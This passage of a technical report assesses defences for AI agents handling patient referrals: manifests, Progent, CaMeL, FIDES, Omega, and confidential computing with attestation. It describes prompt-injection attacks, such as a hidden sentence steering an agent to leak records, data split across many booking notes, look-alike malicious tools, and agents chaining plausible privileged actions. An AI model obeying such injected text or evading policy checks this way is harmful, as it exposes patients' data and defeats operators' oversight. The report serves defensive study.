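Bühler and colleagues checked whether the manifests were right, but did not measure how many tasks agents still completed. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini wrote manifests for 296 popular servers. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of these servers, and the two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out a permission that the person included, which would more likely break the tool than expose the user. Their headline accuracy of 80.9% is less well supported. They sent 96 manifests to the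 servers' developers, most of whom never answered, and the figure comes from about 17 acceptances and four rejections.

### Progent: rules for tool names and arguments

A manifest limits what a tool can reach, whatever the agent uses it for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual tool calls. A Progent rule consists of a tool's name, conditions on its arguments, and "allow" or "forbid". A call that matches no rule fails, and the agent receives an explanation so it can continue with the rest of the task.

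No administrator could write a separate policy for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's words before the agent has read anything else. For the referral, the draft would allow the agent to read this patient's file and book one cardiology appointment. As the task proceeds, the model can propose changes. Progent compares the old and new policies using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Any other change needs approval. OpenShell's policy prover works similarly, but compares the new policy with a fixed limit instead of the previous policy.

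If the hidden sentence causes the drafting model to add a rule for sending email abroad, the solver classifies the rule as an expansion, and the old policy stays in force until somebody approves the change. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement", meaning that permissions can only shrink between approvals.

The Progent evaluation used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the model that drafts the policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the initial draft was never updated, and none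 succeeded with careful human review.

Progent also helped models that were already harder to trick. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist injection better, so the absolute reduction today is probably smaller.

The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because even a person couldn't recognise the trick. They evaluated attacks and task completion, but not speed. Checking a call against rules should take very little time, but updating the policy can add one or two model calls after each tool call, so the doctor would probably notice the delay.

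*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) raises three objections to Progent: it does nothing about attacks on the agent's text answers, its guarantees depend on error-prone policies, and an injected instruction might loosen the rules during an update. The solver addresses the third objection, as long as the person who approves expansions is careful. Shi and colleagues accept the first, and regard misleading text as a problem for the model's own defences. They also accept that users will make mistakes. In a test where attackers aimed their text at the policy updates and the user approved everything, the attack rate rose only slightly.

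For the ministry, the main gap is again the booking note. The doctor's request doesn't specify what the note will contain, so the drafted rule would probably accept any text there.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A rule about arguments applies to the note's text, but the text alone doesn't show where it came from. Information-flow control labels data with its origin and who may read it, and the labels follow the data through the agent's work.

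CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes three parts of the system. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

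For the referral, the plan would be to open the file, have the second model summarise it, find a free appointment, and book it with the summary as the note. The hidden sentence reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step that sends email, but it can still affect the summary. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each call. If the summary includes parts of the record that the cardiologist's clinic may not read, a policy can block the booking.

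*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how many tasks it completes. Progent can instead sit between an existing agent and its tools.

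### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

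readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the doctor and a nurse may read the patient's file, and the doctor and the outside clinic may read the clinic's letter. Only the doctor may then read a summary of both. FIDES applies two policies before a tool call. An action with real consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to those on its list of readers.

On their own, these rules would stop the referral as soon as the agent read the outside letter, because everything after that would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model that has no tools process it.

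When the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can query the second model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it.

The ministry could therefore replace the referral form's free-text box with a choice of "routine" or "urgent" and a diagnosis code from a short list. The second model would fill in both from the file. The hidden sentence could still get a routine patient an urgent appointment, but it couldn't move the record into the form. If the ministry kept the free-text box, FIDES would detect that the cardiologist's clinic isn't on the summary's list of readers, and the doctor would have to check the note before it went out.

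Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table reads tool results directly.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

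The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers, after reading the logs, judged harmless or wrongly scored. The task rates come from runs without attacks. The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares two agents that both had policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, and the agent with no protection completed about 84%.

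OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. With policy checks off, FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent with the same model. Both models are old, so the gap would probably be smaller with a current model. The referral also suits FIDES better than many of the test's banking tasks, which a rule against acting on untrusted text has to block because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

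The zero in the attack column depends on good labels. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so Costa and colleagues marked every type of field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A ministry won't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to treat everything written by outsiders as untrusted. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add delay that the researchers have not yet tried to reduce.

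The labels also do not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books an appointment at an HIV clinic, the booking reveals the likely diagnosis even if the note is empty. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such inferences would mean blocking nearly every outside action once the agent had read anything confidential.

### The labels in Microsoft's products

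Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental implementations of these ideas in GitHub's command-line coding assistant and in the Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's MCP server can also label the text it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository and as private if it comes from a private one.

The Agent Framework version works only in Python so far. When a tool returns data without a label, the framework treats the data as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, which is correct for integrity, because tools that don't accept untrusted input will then not run. But if the ministry forgot to label the output of its patient database, the framework would treat the records as public, and a tool that accepts untrusted input could send them anywhere. The ministry should change the default to private, which the framework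 allows.

Another limitation is that labels only get stricter during a run. If the main model reads one outside letter directly, everything that follows counts as untrusted, even work unrelated to the letter. The framework hides untrusted text in variables by default, which avoids most of this problem.

### When a foreign model makes the plan

A ministry may want a foreign model to plan its agents' work because the best domestic model is weaker. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes a design in which the foreign model can only suggest actions and local software decides which to execute.

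1. **Contract.** A local program turns the proposal into a structured contract that specifies the action, its target and how to undo it.
2. **Evidence.** Another program collects facts that bear on the decision, such as an open incident ticket or a tag showing where data must stay, and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
3. **Risk score.** A weighted sum combines the number of systems affected, the extra privileges needed, the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and the uncertainty.
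4. **Checks.** A low-risk action needs only a policy check. A riskier one also needs votes from several independent validators, and the riskiest permitted actions need human signatures. Some actions, such as deleting audit logs, can never run autonomously.
5. **Certificate.** If the proposal passes, a trusted component signs a certificate that covers only this contract and evidence, for a limited time.
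6. **Execution.** A local broker, the only component with working credentials, verifies the certificate. It also checks that nobody has revoked it and that conditions haven't changed, and then carries out the action.

A referral booking is easy to undo, so it would probably need only a policy check. A proposal to send the record abroad would violate the rule on where data must stay.

He and Yu built a prototype that creates contracts, evaluates Rego policies, signs and revokes certificates, and records each decision so that an auditor can replay it. They ran 500 proposed actions through it five times on one workstation. A policy check alone took 1.84 milliseconds at the median, and a vote by three validators took 185 milliseconds. The system chose the same level of checking as a panel of three experts in 96.8% of cases. It let through unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%, which is ten actions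 if the rate is a share of all 2,500 attempts.

The actions targeted simulated systems, and the evidence came from recorded or invented data. He and Yu list seven alternatives for comparison, such as human approval for everything, but give results only for their own system. They did not run the case of a foreign model in a sovereign cloud, which appears only as a one-paragraph walkthrough, along with three other cases. Their argument that an agent can't act without a certificate is a proof sketch that assumes the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker and nobody steals the signing key.

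The design also controls what the foreign model can do, but not what it can learn. In the walkthrough, the operator keeps sensitive material away from the model. But summarising the patient's file for the referral requires reading it. The ministry could combine this design with CaMeL's division of labour. A foreign model would write the plan from a request containing only a patient number, and a local model would read the file.

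### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Each of these systems depends on rules that fit the task. A rule that is too narrow fails visibly, as when the doctor can't book the appointment and complains, but one that is too broad usually goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Complaints therefore gradually push an administrator towards broader rules.

When Bühler and colleagues sent developers manifests to check, some of those who replied found permissions that were too broad, but none reported a missing one. One said a server didn't need permission to read files because it only contacted web services. Another said a server should read only the environment variables it uses, not all of them. The researchers reply that their manifests are a first draft for people to refine, and that AgentBound asks the user to name the variables when the server runs.

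Progent writes a new policy for each task, which avoids the problem of a single broad policy. Its remaining failures on Agent Security Bench mostly involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. If somebody added a malicious tool called "cardiology booking helper" to the ministry's system, the drafting model might well allow it. Manual rules that drew on human knowledge of the tools reduced the attack rate to zero. For the ministry, a fixed list of approved tools would serve the same purpose.

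### Approval fatigue

When a policy author is unsure and chooses "ask", the doctor has to make the decision instead. The example policy prompts the doctor once per referral, so a doctor with ten referrals a day gets ten questions, nearly all about ordinary letters, and will probably start approving them unread. Costa and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this habit.

Microsoft's approach asks the user only when an action would show information to someone who couldn't already see it. Its example is a Rego policy for posting in a Teams chat channel. The policy allows the message if the agent has read only trusted data, or if every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and lists who would newly gain access. It lists them by ID number, which a user is unlikely to recognise, so a ministry should show names instead.

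Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval, which they consider a low burden. He and Yu estimate that their design sends people 68.2% fewer actions than a queue in which a person approves everything, which still leaves nearly a third for people to review. They argue that people will review better if they see a structured contract and a summary of the evidence instead of the model's reasoning, but they did not test this with real reviewers. They also list rubber-stamping under pressure as a remaining risk.

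The ministry can reduce the number of questions by giving routine letters a fixed form. If a letter contains only a name, a date and a diagnosis code, and goes to the clinic named in the doctor's request, the policy can allow it without asking the doctor. The doctor then sees questions only about unusual letters.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The example policy evaluates each request separately. Suppose the ministry has limited booking notes to 300 characters and the patient's record has 6,000. A hijacked agent could split the record across the notes of 20 appointments, and the policy would allow every booking.

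The policy engine keeps no record of earlier requests. AWS explains that a Cedar policy depends only on the request's principal, action, resource, context and tags, so the enforcement point has to supply any relevant history in the context. Here, a count of bookings for the task would be enough, with a rule that allows only one, though such rules catch only the sequences that someone anticipated.

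Labels are more general because they carry some history with the data. Once the agent has read both an untrusted letter and a confidential file, FIDES restricts every later call, however the agent came to read them. Microsoft's example is a coding agent that reads a malicious request in a public repository and then fetches data from a private one. Each read is harmless alone, and the labels block the public comment that would leak the data. But they wouldn't stop an agent from making 20 useless bookings with harmless notes, since no confidential data goes anywhere it shouldn't. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could also check the sequence of earlier actions, but the policies they tested check only the latest action.

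He and Yu motivate their design with an agent that opens a firewall, widens an account's permissions, reverts a program to an older version and exports logs, giving a plausible reason each time. But their admission test evaluates one contract at a time, and their experts labelled the 500 test actions individually. A human reviewer might notice the pattern, and an administrator who noticed it could suspend the whole class of actions. The prototype's results don't show how often either would happen.

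### Mistakes by the policy author

A policy engine can't correct a rule that its author got wrong, but some designs limit the damage. In Cedar, the ministry's data protection office could write one policy that forbids sending patient records abroad. A programmer who later added a careless permit policy couldn't undo it, because a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. Cedar also reports which policies determined each decision, so an auditor can trace a bad approval to the policy that allowed it.

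Similarly, Progent lets an organisation set general rules that rank above the policy for each task. A general "forbid" works as it would in Cedar. But a general "allow" is also final, so Progent skips the task policy for any call that matches it. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used general rules to allow harmless tools that only read information. If the ministry followed this example and treated `read_file` as harmless, the agent could read any file that its credentials allowed, because Progent would never apply the rule limiting it to one patient.

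Logic tools can find some policy errors before they cause harm. For example, an SMT solver can prove that a new policy permits nothing the old one blocked, but not that the old policy was right or that "cardiology-clinic" in the policy refers to the correct organisation.

Microsoft suggests a dry run for new policies, in which the Agent Framework labels data but blocks nothing. The developer compares the labels with the policy to see which calls it would have blocked. Legitimate calls that show up as violations reveal rules that are too narrow. The dry run won't reveal a rule that is too broad unless somebody attacks during the trial, so the ministry should add attacks of its own. It can save the three requests from the example as automatic tests and run them after every change to the policy, with "deny" as the expected result for the booking that contains the whole record. The example policy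 would fail that test until somebody wrote a rule for the note.

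## Can the cloud operator be kept out of an agent's data?

Even a flawless policy would leave the patient's file open to the people who run the machine, because the sandbox, the supervisor and the enforcement point are all programs on the operator's computer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that protections inside an application don't stop a provider with this access. Confidential computing is meant to make the access technically impossible.

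### What the ministry's own keys protect

Many cloud customers already hold their own encryption keys. If the ministry keeps the key to its patient files on a server in its own building, the cloud stores only encrypted files, and an administrator who copies a disk can't read them. Encryption also protects the files as they move between data centres.

But the model can't summarise an encrypted file. When the doctor asks for a referral, the agent's software fetches the key, decrypts the file and puts the text in memory. An administrator who copies the memory at that moment gets the file, and probably the key as well. The Swiss NCSC's *Confidential computing* (2025) likewise notes that cryptography can secure storage and transmission effectively, but that processing remains difficult to secure, particularly when the cloud provider manages the software and the machine.

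Agents keep text in memory for longer than most programs do. The referral agent holds the file for the whole task, and the model server keeps a cache from which somebody could reconstruct the conversation. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between about two minutes and nearly three hours.

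### Confidential VMs

A cloud operator runs many virtual machines (VMs) on one computer using a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Programs inside the VM can read the data normally, but an administrator who copies the memory from outside gets ciphertext. The processor also detects attempts to alter the memory or replace it with an old copy, which a hostile hypervisor could otherwise use to interfere with a program it can't read.

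The two main designs for cloud servers, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, so the ministry could move its agent into one largely unchanged. Intel's older SGX protects one process at a time and has little room for a whole agent. The drawback of protecting a whole VM is a larger trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the operating system inside the VM and every program with broad privileges there.

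Forough and colleagues note that two confidential VMs on AMD hardware cannot share protected memory directly, because each VM has its own key. Agents in different VMs therefore have to exchange encrypted messages, which is slower. Intel's design offers less structure for separating programs inside one VM, which is a different weakness for agents.

Forough and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The ministry would not be an early adopter of the hardware, but it might well be among the first to use it for agents.

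### Confidential GPUs

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Without further protection, the patient's file would be readable in that memory once it left the confidential VM. Other tenants are also a risk. A flaw known as LeftoverLocals allowed one customer's program to read what another customer's model had left in shared GPU memory.

NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The confidential VM and the GPU authenticate each other, agree on session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The host can't read the GPU's protected memory. In newer servers with several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the links between the GPUs. This mode still depends on a confidential VM on the main processor, because the text is readable there before it goes to the GPU.

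The speed penalty is small if the software suits the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard serving software, the loss was 30–40%.

Most of the large penalty came from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel, and some software sends hundreds of them for every piece of text the model generates. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step as one unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. The ministry should therefore ask a supplier for figures on its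 own model and software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they assumed that the hardware was secure. They did not measure attestation or confidential VM startup time.

### Measure, sign, verify, release the key

An operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the ministry that it is confidential. Attestation lets the ministry check this before it sends any patient data. A typical sequence has four steps, similar to those in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

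1. The processor measures the software that the VM starts with, by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Changing one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The VM creates a new pair of keys, and the ministry's key server sends it a random number. The processor signs a report containing the software's fingerprint, the random number and a fingerprint of the VM's public key. A chain of certificates links the signature to the chip maker.
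3. The key server verifies the signature and the version of the processor's firmware. The random number shows that the report is new. The server then looks for the software's fingerprint on its list of approved versions.
4. If everything matches, the key server releases the key to the patient files, encrypted so that only this VM can open it.

The operator's network carries all these messages, but the operator can't use them because it doesn't have the VM's private key. If an administrator adds a line of code that copies every patient file, the fingerprint changes and the key server refuses to release a key.

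Whether any of this helps depends on where the key server runs. Cloud providers offer convenient key services that check attestation reports themselves, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider running such a service can technically bypass its rules and decrypt the data. An attacker who takes over the customer's administrator account can also decrypt the data by making a small change to the access rules. The ministry should therefore run the key server itself.

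When the ministry fixes a security hole in its agent, it must remove the old version from the list of approved versions. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version, pass the check and exploit the hole. The list must also exclude VMs in debug mode, where an administrator can watch the programs run.

### What the fingerprint covers

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four levels of attestation.

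| Attestation level | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The processor and its security engine |
| 2 | The firmware that protects memory and starts the VM |
| 3 | The kernel of the operating system inside the VM |
| 4 | Everything else, including the agent |

Basic attestation mainly covers the first two levels, and only when the VM starts, while the referral agent is at the fourth. Thijsman and colleagues report that customers often receive evidence about the platform but little or none about the code that runs inside the VM. A ministry could thus verify that the processor is a genuine AMD chip with current firmware and still not know whether the operator had supplied an altered agent. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) accordingly asks cloud providers to support remote attestation of the entire trusted computing base.

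One way to reach the fourth level is to have each stage of the start-up measure the next one before running it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that also measures each AI application while the VM runs, using an added component in the VM's kernel. A key service gives secrets only to applications that pass. This also protects the application against administrators who can log in to the confidential VM itself, such as staff of the company that maintains the agent for the ministry.

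A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. The ministry could then have its own experts inspect the agent's source code, compile it and compare the program's fingerprint with the one in the report.

Even complete attestation identifies only the software. A letter with a hidden instruction is data, so reading it doesn't change the agent's fingerprint. The ministry's key server would therefore give the patient's file to a genuine, approved agent even if an attacker were already directing it.

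### Why model makers want the same protection

The maker of a proprietary model has a similar problem with its weights. To run the model in a European cloud, it has to put the weights on machines that the cloud operator controls. If the model ran in the ministry's own server room, the ministry could copy the weights.

Attestation can help protect the vendor's model weights. The vendor delivers the weights encrypted, and its key server releases the key only to a VM with approved software. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models whose theft would be dangerous. Some designs save time by protecting only the sensitive parts of a model, but this is risky. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on one such design that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

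This could let the ministry run stronger models in its own country, but the ministry would then depend on the vendor to start them. A VM loses the key when it restarts and must request it again, so a vendor under an order like the one in June 2026 could refuse, and the model would not start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the makers of particularly risky models keep the key server offline except when a VM needs it. The ministry could ask for a domestic third party to hold a copy of the key, but a vendor worried about theft may not agree.

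The vendor's secrets and the ministry's would also be in the same VM, and a standard confidential VM is designed on the assumption that everything inside it is trustworthy. The software that loads the weights could leak the patient's file, or one of the ministry's programs could steal the weights. If the source code is open or shared, both sides can inspect the program that handles their secrets.

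2cVM, a system by Thijsman and colleagues, adds a barrier inside the VM. Each party's code runs in a separate WebAssembly sandbox, a restricted environment that web browsers also use. A manifest lists the participants and the permitted data flows between them. Attestation covers the manifest, and nobody can change it while the VM runs. In benchmarks on ordinary hardware, the combined overhead ranged from negligible to a factor of about two, and was highest for programs that access memory in an irregular order.

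### Omega puts many agents in one VM

Giving each agent its own confidential VM is the simplest design, but Bodea, Misono and colleagues found it impractical at scale (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). A confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start in their tests, and an AMD server supports only about 500 at once. Their system, Omega, runs many agents in one confidential VM with a confidential GPU. Another system, Airlock, uses two confidential VMs. Forough and colleagues consider Omega one of the more complete designs in the research literature.

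Omega uses privilege levels, a feature of AMD's processors, to separate the programs inside the VM. Code at one level can't read the memory of a more privileged level unless that level permits it.

| Privilege level | What runs there | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures the software at start-up and sets the memory permissions of the other levels |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Manage storage and the GPU, start agents, check policies, write the log |
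| 2 (lowest) | Agents and the model service | Do the work |

For a referral, the orchestrator would start the agent at level 2 with its own memory and no direct access to the network or the disk. All the agent's requests would go through level 1. When the agent needed the model, the orchestrator would check the request and pass it through shared memory to the model service. The model service is a separate program that holds the weights and communicates with the GPU, so the agent would never have access to the weights. It can handle requests from many agents together, which uses the GPU more efficiently.

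The policy layer works much like the enforcement point described earlier, and Omega translates its rules into Rego. A rule can specify a tool server, a function and permitted argument values, and can require the user's permission. It can also count calls, so the ministry could limit the agent to one booking per task.

Omega logs model requests, tool calls and policy decisions, and returns the relevant entries with each result. It encrypts the log before writing it to the operator's disks and uses a trusted counter, so the ministry would notice if somebody altered an entry or restored an older copy. The operator could still destroy the log, but the ministry would notice that too.

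Omega encrypts the ministry's tool calls on the network, but its protection ends at the patient database, which has to decrypt them. If the same operator hosts that database in an ordinary VM, an administrator can read the file there without touching the agent. The database and the booking system therefore also need to run in confidential VMs or on machines the operator doesn't control.

### Differential attestation

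Checking everything for every request would be slow, so Omega splits the work by how often each part changes. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

The ministry's software first verifies the platform. It sends a random number and receives one report covering the VM, the GPU and a public key. The two sides then use that key to set up an encrypted connection. When an application first runs, Omega measures its agents, model and policy, and stores the resulting fingerprints in protected memory. For each request after that, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and attaches the stored fingerprints. The doctor's software can then verify which model and agent produced the referral.

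Bodea and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. Tamarin proved that if the final report passes verification, a genuine Omega system computed the result and the attacker learned neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the chip makers' attestation works. It covers only the protocol's design, so it can't rule out a bug in Omega's code.

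### How fast Omega runs

The speed tests compared Omega with running each agent in its own container, ordinary VM or confidential VM. The agents used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to carry out tasks on simulated websites.

| | Container per agent | Confidential VM per agent | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | About 0.03 s | About 18 s | About 0.1 s |
| Time to the first piece of an answer | 20 ms | 32 ms | 31 ms |
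| Memory for many idle agents | 1.5 GiB less than Omega | About 10.6 times as much as Omega | |

Bodea and colleagues report that Omega starts 3.3 times slower than a container and 181 times faster than a confidential VM, and the start-up times for containers and Omega are calculated from those ratios. Omega is faster than a confidential VM because it starts the agent in a VM that is already running, but that VM still has to be started first.

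Over whole tasks, Omega was 5–20% faster per turn than separate confidential VMs. It was on average 7% slower than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, both of which ran the GPU without its confidential mode. The paper's summary, that Omega matches non-confidential deployments, fits the result for ordinary VMs much better than the one for containers. For a referral that takes a minute, 36% would add about 20 seconds, which a doctor would notice but probably accept.

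All these results come from a prototype without the privilege-level isolation. It also lacks the measured start-up that the attestation design needs. Bodea and colleagues estimated the delay that the isolation would add by timing one round trip between privilege levels, about 0.01 milliseconds, and counting how often an agent would need one. The estimated delay was 0.005–0.03% per task, which would be trivial even if the estimate were ten times too low. But a timing estimate is not evidence of security. They did not test whether an agent that breaks out of its own process can reach the policy engine, which the privilege levels are meant to prevent.

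### What the policy tests measured

To test security, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP tools. They wrote their own attacks for five scenarios, each with 20 user requests and a malicious instruction in the agent's context, and ran them ten times with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b.

| Attack | Success without policies | Success with policies |
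|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating an action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing a legitimate action, such as the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

The researchers got these zeros with simulated tools and a policy they wrote for each scenario, already knowing the attacks. The zero in the last row also depends on the user refusing the altered action. A ministry's policy author, who doesn't know the next attack, should expect a higher rate.

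Blocking an attack also didn't fully restore the agent's normal behavior. GPT-OSS-120b made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with policies. The improvement came from the refusal message, which sometimes led the model back to the user's task. Under attack, policies raised a smaller DeepSeek model's rate only from 18.3% to 27.3%, so a hijacked agent on a weak model would often fail to book the appointment. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a model call.

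The same rules would stop the same calls in an ordinary cloud without confidential hardware. The hardware adds protection against an operator who wants to switch the rules off or change them without telling the ministry.

### The cost of attestation per request

The speed comparisons leave out the time for measuring software. Separate tests put it at 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, plus about 0.2 seconds for the input and output of each exchange. If *n* requests share one set of the first three measurements, the attestation time per request is

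(8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6) / *n* + 0.2 seconds.

| Requests sharing the measurements | Attestation time per request |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing cached) | 25.7 s |
| 10 | 2.75 s |
| 100 | 0.46 s |
| 1,000 | 0.23 s |

Attestation for 100 referrals would take almost 43 minutes without caching and about 46 seconds with it. Above roughly 130 requests, the fixed 0.2 seconds per request accounts for most of the time, so caching for longer would save little.

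A ministry with hundreds of referrals a day could therefore repeat the full check every morning and add almost no time per patient. It would have to repeat the check anyway after a restart or a software update. The model's share of the time would probably grow with a larger model, because the fingerprint has to cover all the weights. These figures hold only if the requests use the same agent. If the ministry ran ten different agents on one platform, each would add 1.6 seconds.

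### An operator with the machines in its building

In Omega's threat model, the attacker may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service, but a real cloud operator has physical access to the servers.

Weak protection against physical attacks is common to the whole field. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that confidential-computing processors protect against attackers who work through software, and describes Microsoft's and Google's confidential services as essentially joint products of a chip maker and a cloud operator. The customer relies on the chip maker for encryption and on the operator for physical security. In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server's memory connection exposed data that the processor had encrypted. AMD, in *Compromising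 Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), replied that such attacks are outside the scope of their protection.

The replies are consistent with the companies' earlier promises, but they matter for the ministry's choice of operator. A remote administrator curious about a politician's medical file cannot carry out a physical attack, but a government that can give orders to the operator might be able to, because the operator can send staff to the machine. The RAND standard that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite requires protection against physical attacks for the most sensitive models, but AMD and Intel do not promise that protection.

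The ministry can reduce the risk by keeping the servers in its own building, or a domestic company's, and letting a foreign cloud company administer them remotely. The foreign company would then have no physical access, and confidential VMs would limit what it could read over the network. Whoever runs the building would still have physical access, so the ministry would have to trust them, but they would be under its own country's laws.

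### What the operator can still observe

Side channels are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or the parts of memory it uses. The operator can watch some of these remotely. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research in which software on the host traced the memory use of confidential VMs on Intel processors. AMD considers the techniques known and outside its threat model. It recommends that developers write constant-time code, whose timing and memory use don't depend on secret data.

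Programmers can do that for a short encryption routine, but it is much harder for a language model, which does different work for different text. Forough and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied these leaks for language models in protected environments. Nobody can therefore quantify how much of a patient's file an operator could infer, though it is probably far less than a copy of the memory would contain.

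Encryption hides the contents of a tool call, but usually not its destination, time or size, so the cloud operator can still learn something from ordinary traffic. If the referral agent connects to an oncology clinic's booking server a minute after a known patient leaves the doctor's office, the operator could infer the referral without reading the note. The ministry could send all bookings through one central server of its own, so that the operator sees only that server's address as the destination.

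An operator can also restore an old copy of a VM's stored data. If a doctor cancels a referral and the operator then restores the data from an hour earlier, an agent relying on that data might book the appointment again. Omega's counter is meant to detect this for the agent's long-term memory, but Forough and colleagues say that many other systems attest the software but protect its stored state much less well.

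### Trust in the chip makers

With attestation, the ministry no longer has to take the operator's word about the software, but it has to trust AMD or Intel, and also NVIDIA if the model runs on a confidential GPU. All three companies are American, and this dependence remains even in a level 4 cloud. When a GPU is used, the patient's file passes through both it and the main processor, so a serious flaw in either could expose the file.

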